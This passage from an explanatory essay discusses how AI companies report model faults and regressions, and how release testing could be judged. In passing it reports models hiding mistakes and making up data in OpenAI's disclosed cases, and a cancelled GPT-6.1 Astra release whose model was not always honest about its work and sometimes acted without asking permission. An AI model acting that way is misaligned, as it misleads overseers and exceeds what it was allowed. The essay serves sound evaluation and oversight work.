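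The goblins did little harm, but a dangerous habit could spread in the same way. If the shop trains its assistant to be more generous in disputes, it also needs to test ordinary refund requests. Comparing releases with a fixed starting point, as Hamm and Zhang did, would make slow changes easier to see.

### What companies' reports leave out

Companies choose which faults to write about and how to explain them. On 9 September 2025, a notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved faults, while the full report eight days later described three. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions that some users said Claude Code passed tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected. The 2026 report did not address this concern.

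Outside evidence can partly fill such gaps. InfoQ also reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but the shift could also reflect a change in the tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and set out how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*), but under that arrangement it still reports on its own models.

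These reports also seldom describe the faults that tests caught, so the number of reports a company publishes is a poor measure of how good its tests are. Suppose two companies each develop 20 harmful changes. One catches 18 before release and the other catches none, but users of each company's product notice only two. Each company then publishes two reports, although the first company's tests are much better.

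Companies occasionally reveal a fault that they caught before release. Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October 2026. The model had become less lazy, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

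Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell which warnings deserve attention. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its expert testers, but its report doesn't show how often testers doubt updates that turn out well. Suppose they doubt 10 of 50 updates, and two of those 10 prove harmful, compared with one of the other 40. Their doubts would be a useful warning, since 20% of the doubted updates were harmful and only 2.5% of the others, but blocking every doubted update would also stop eight good ones. A team can collect these figures only if it records the testers' opinions before every release, including the successful ones.

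A team can also run its current tests on old versions with known faults. Anthropic did this with its automated code reviewer, giving it the code changes that had introduced the idle-session bug. When given enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic did not report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.
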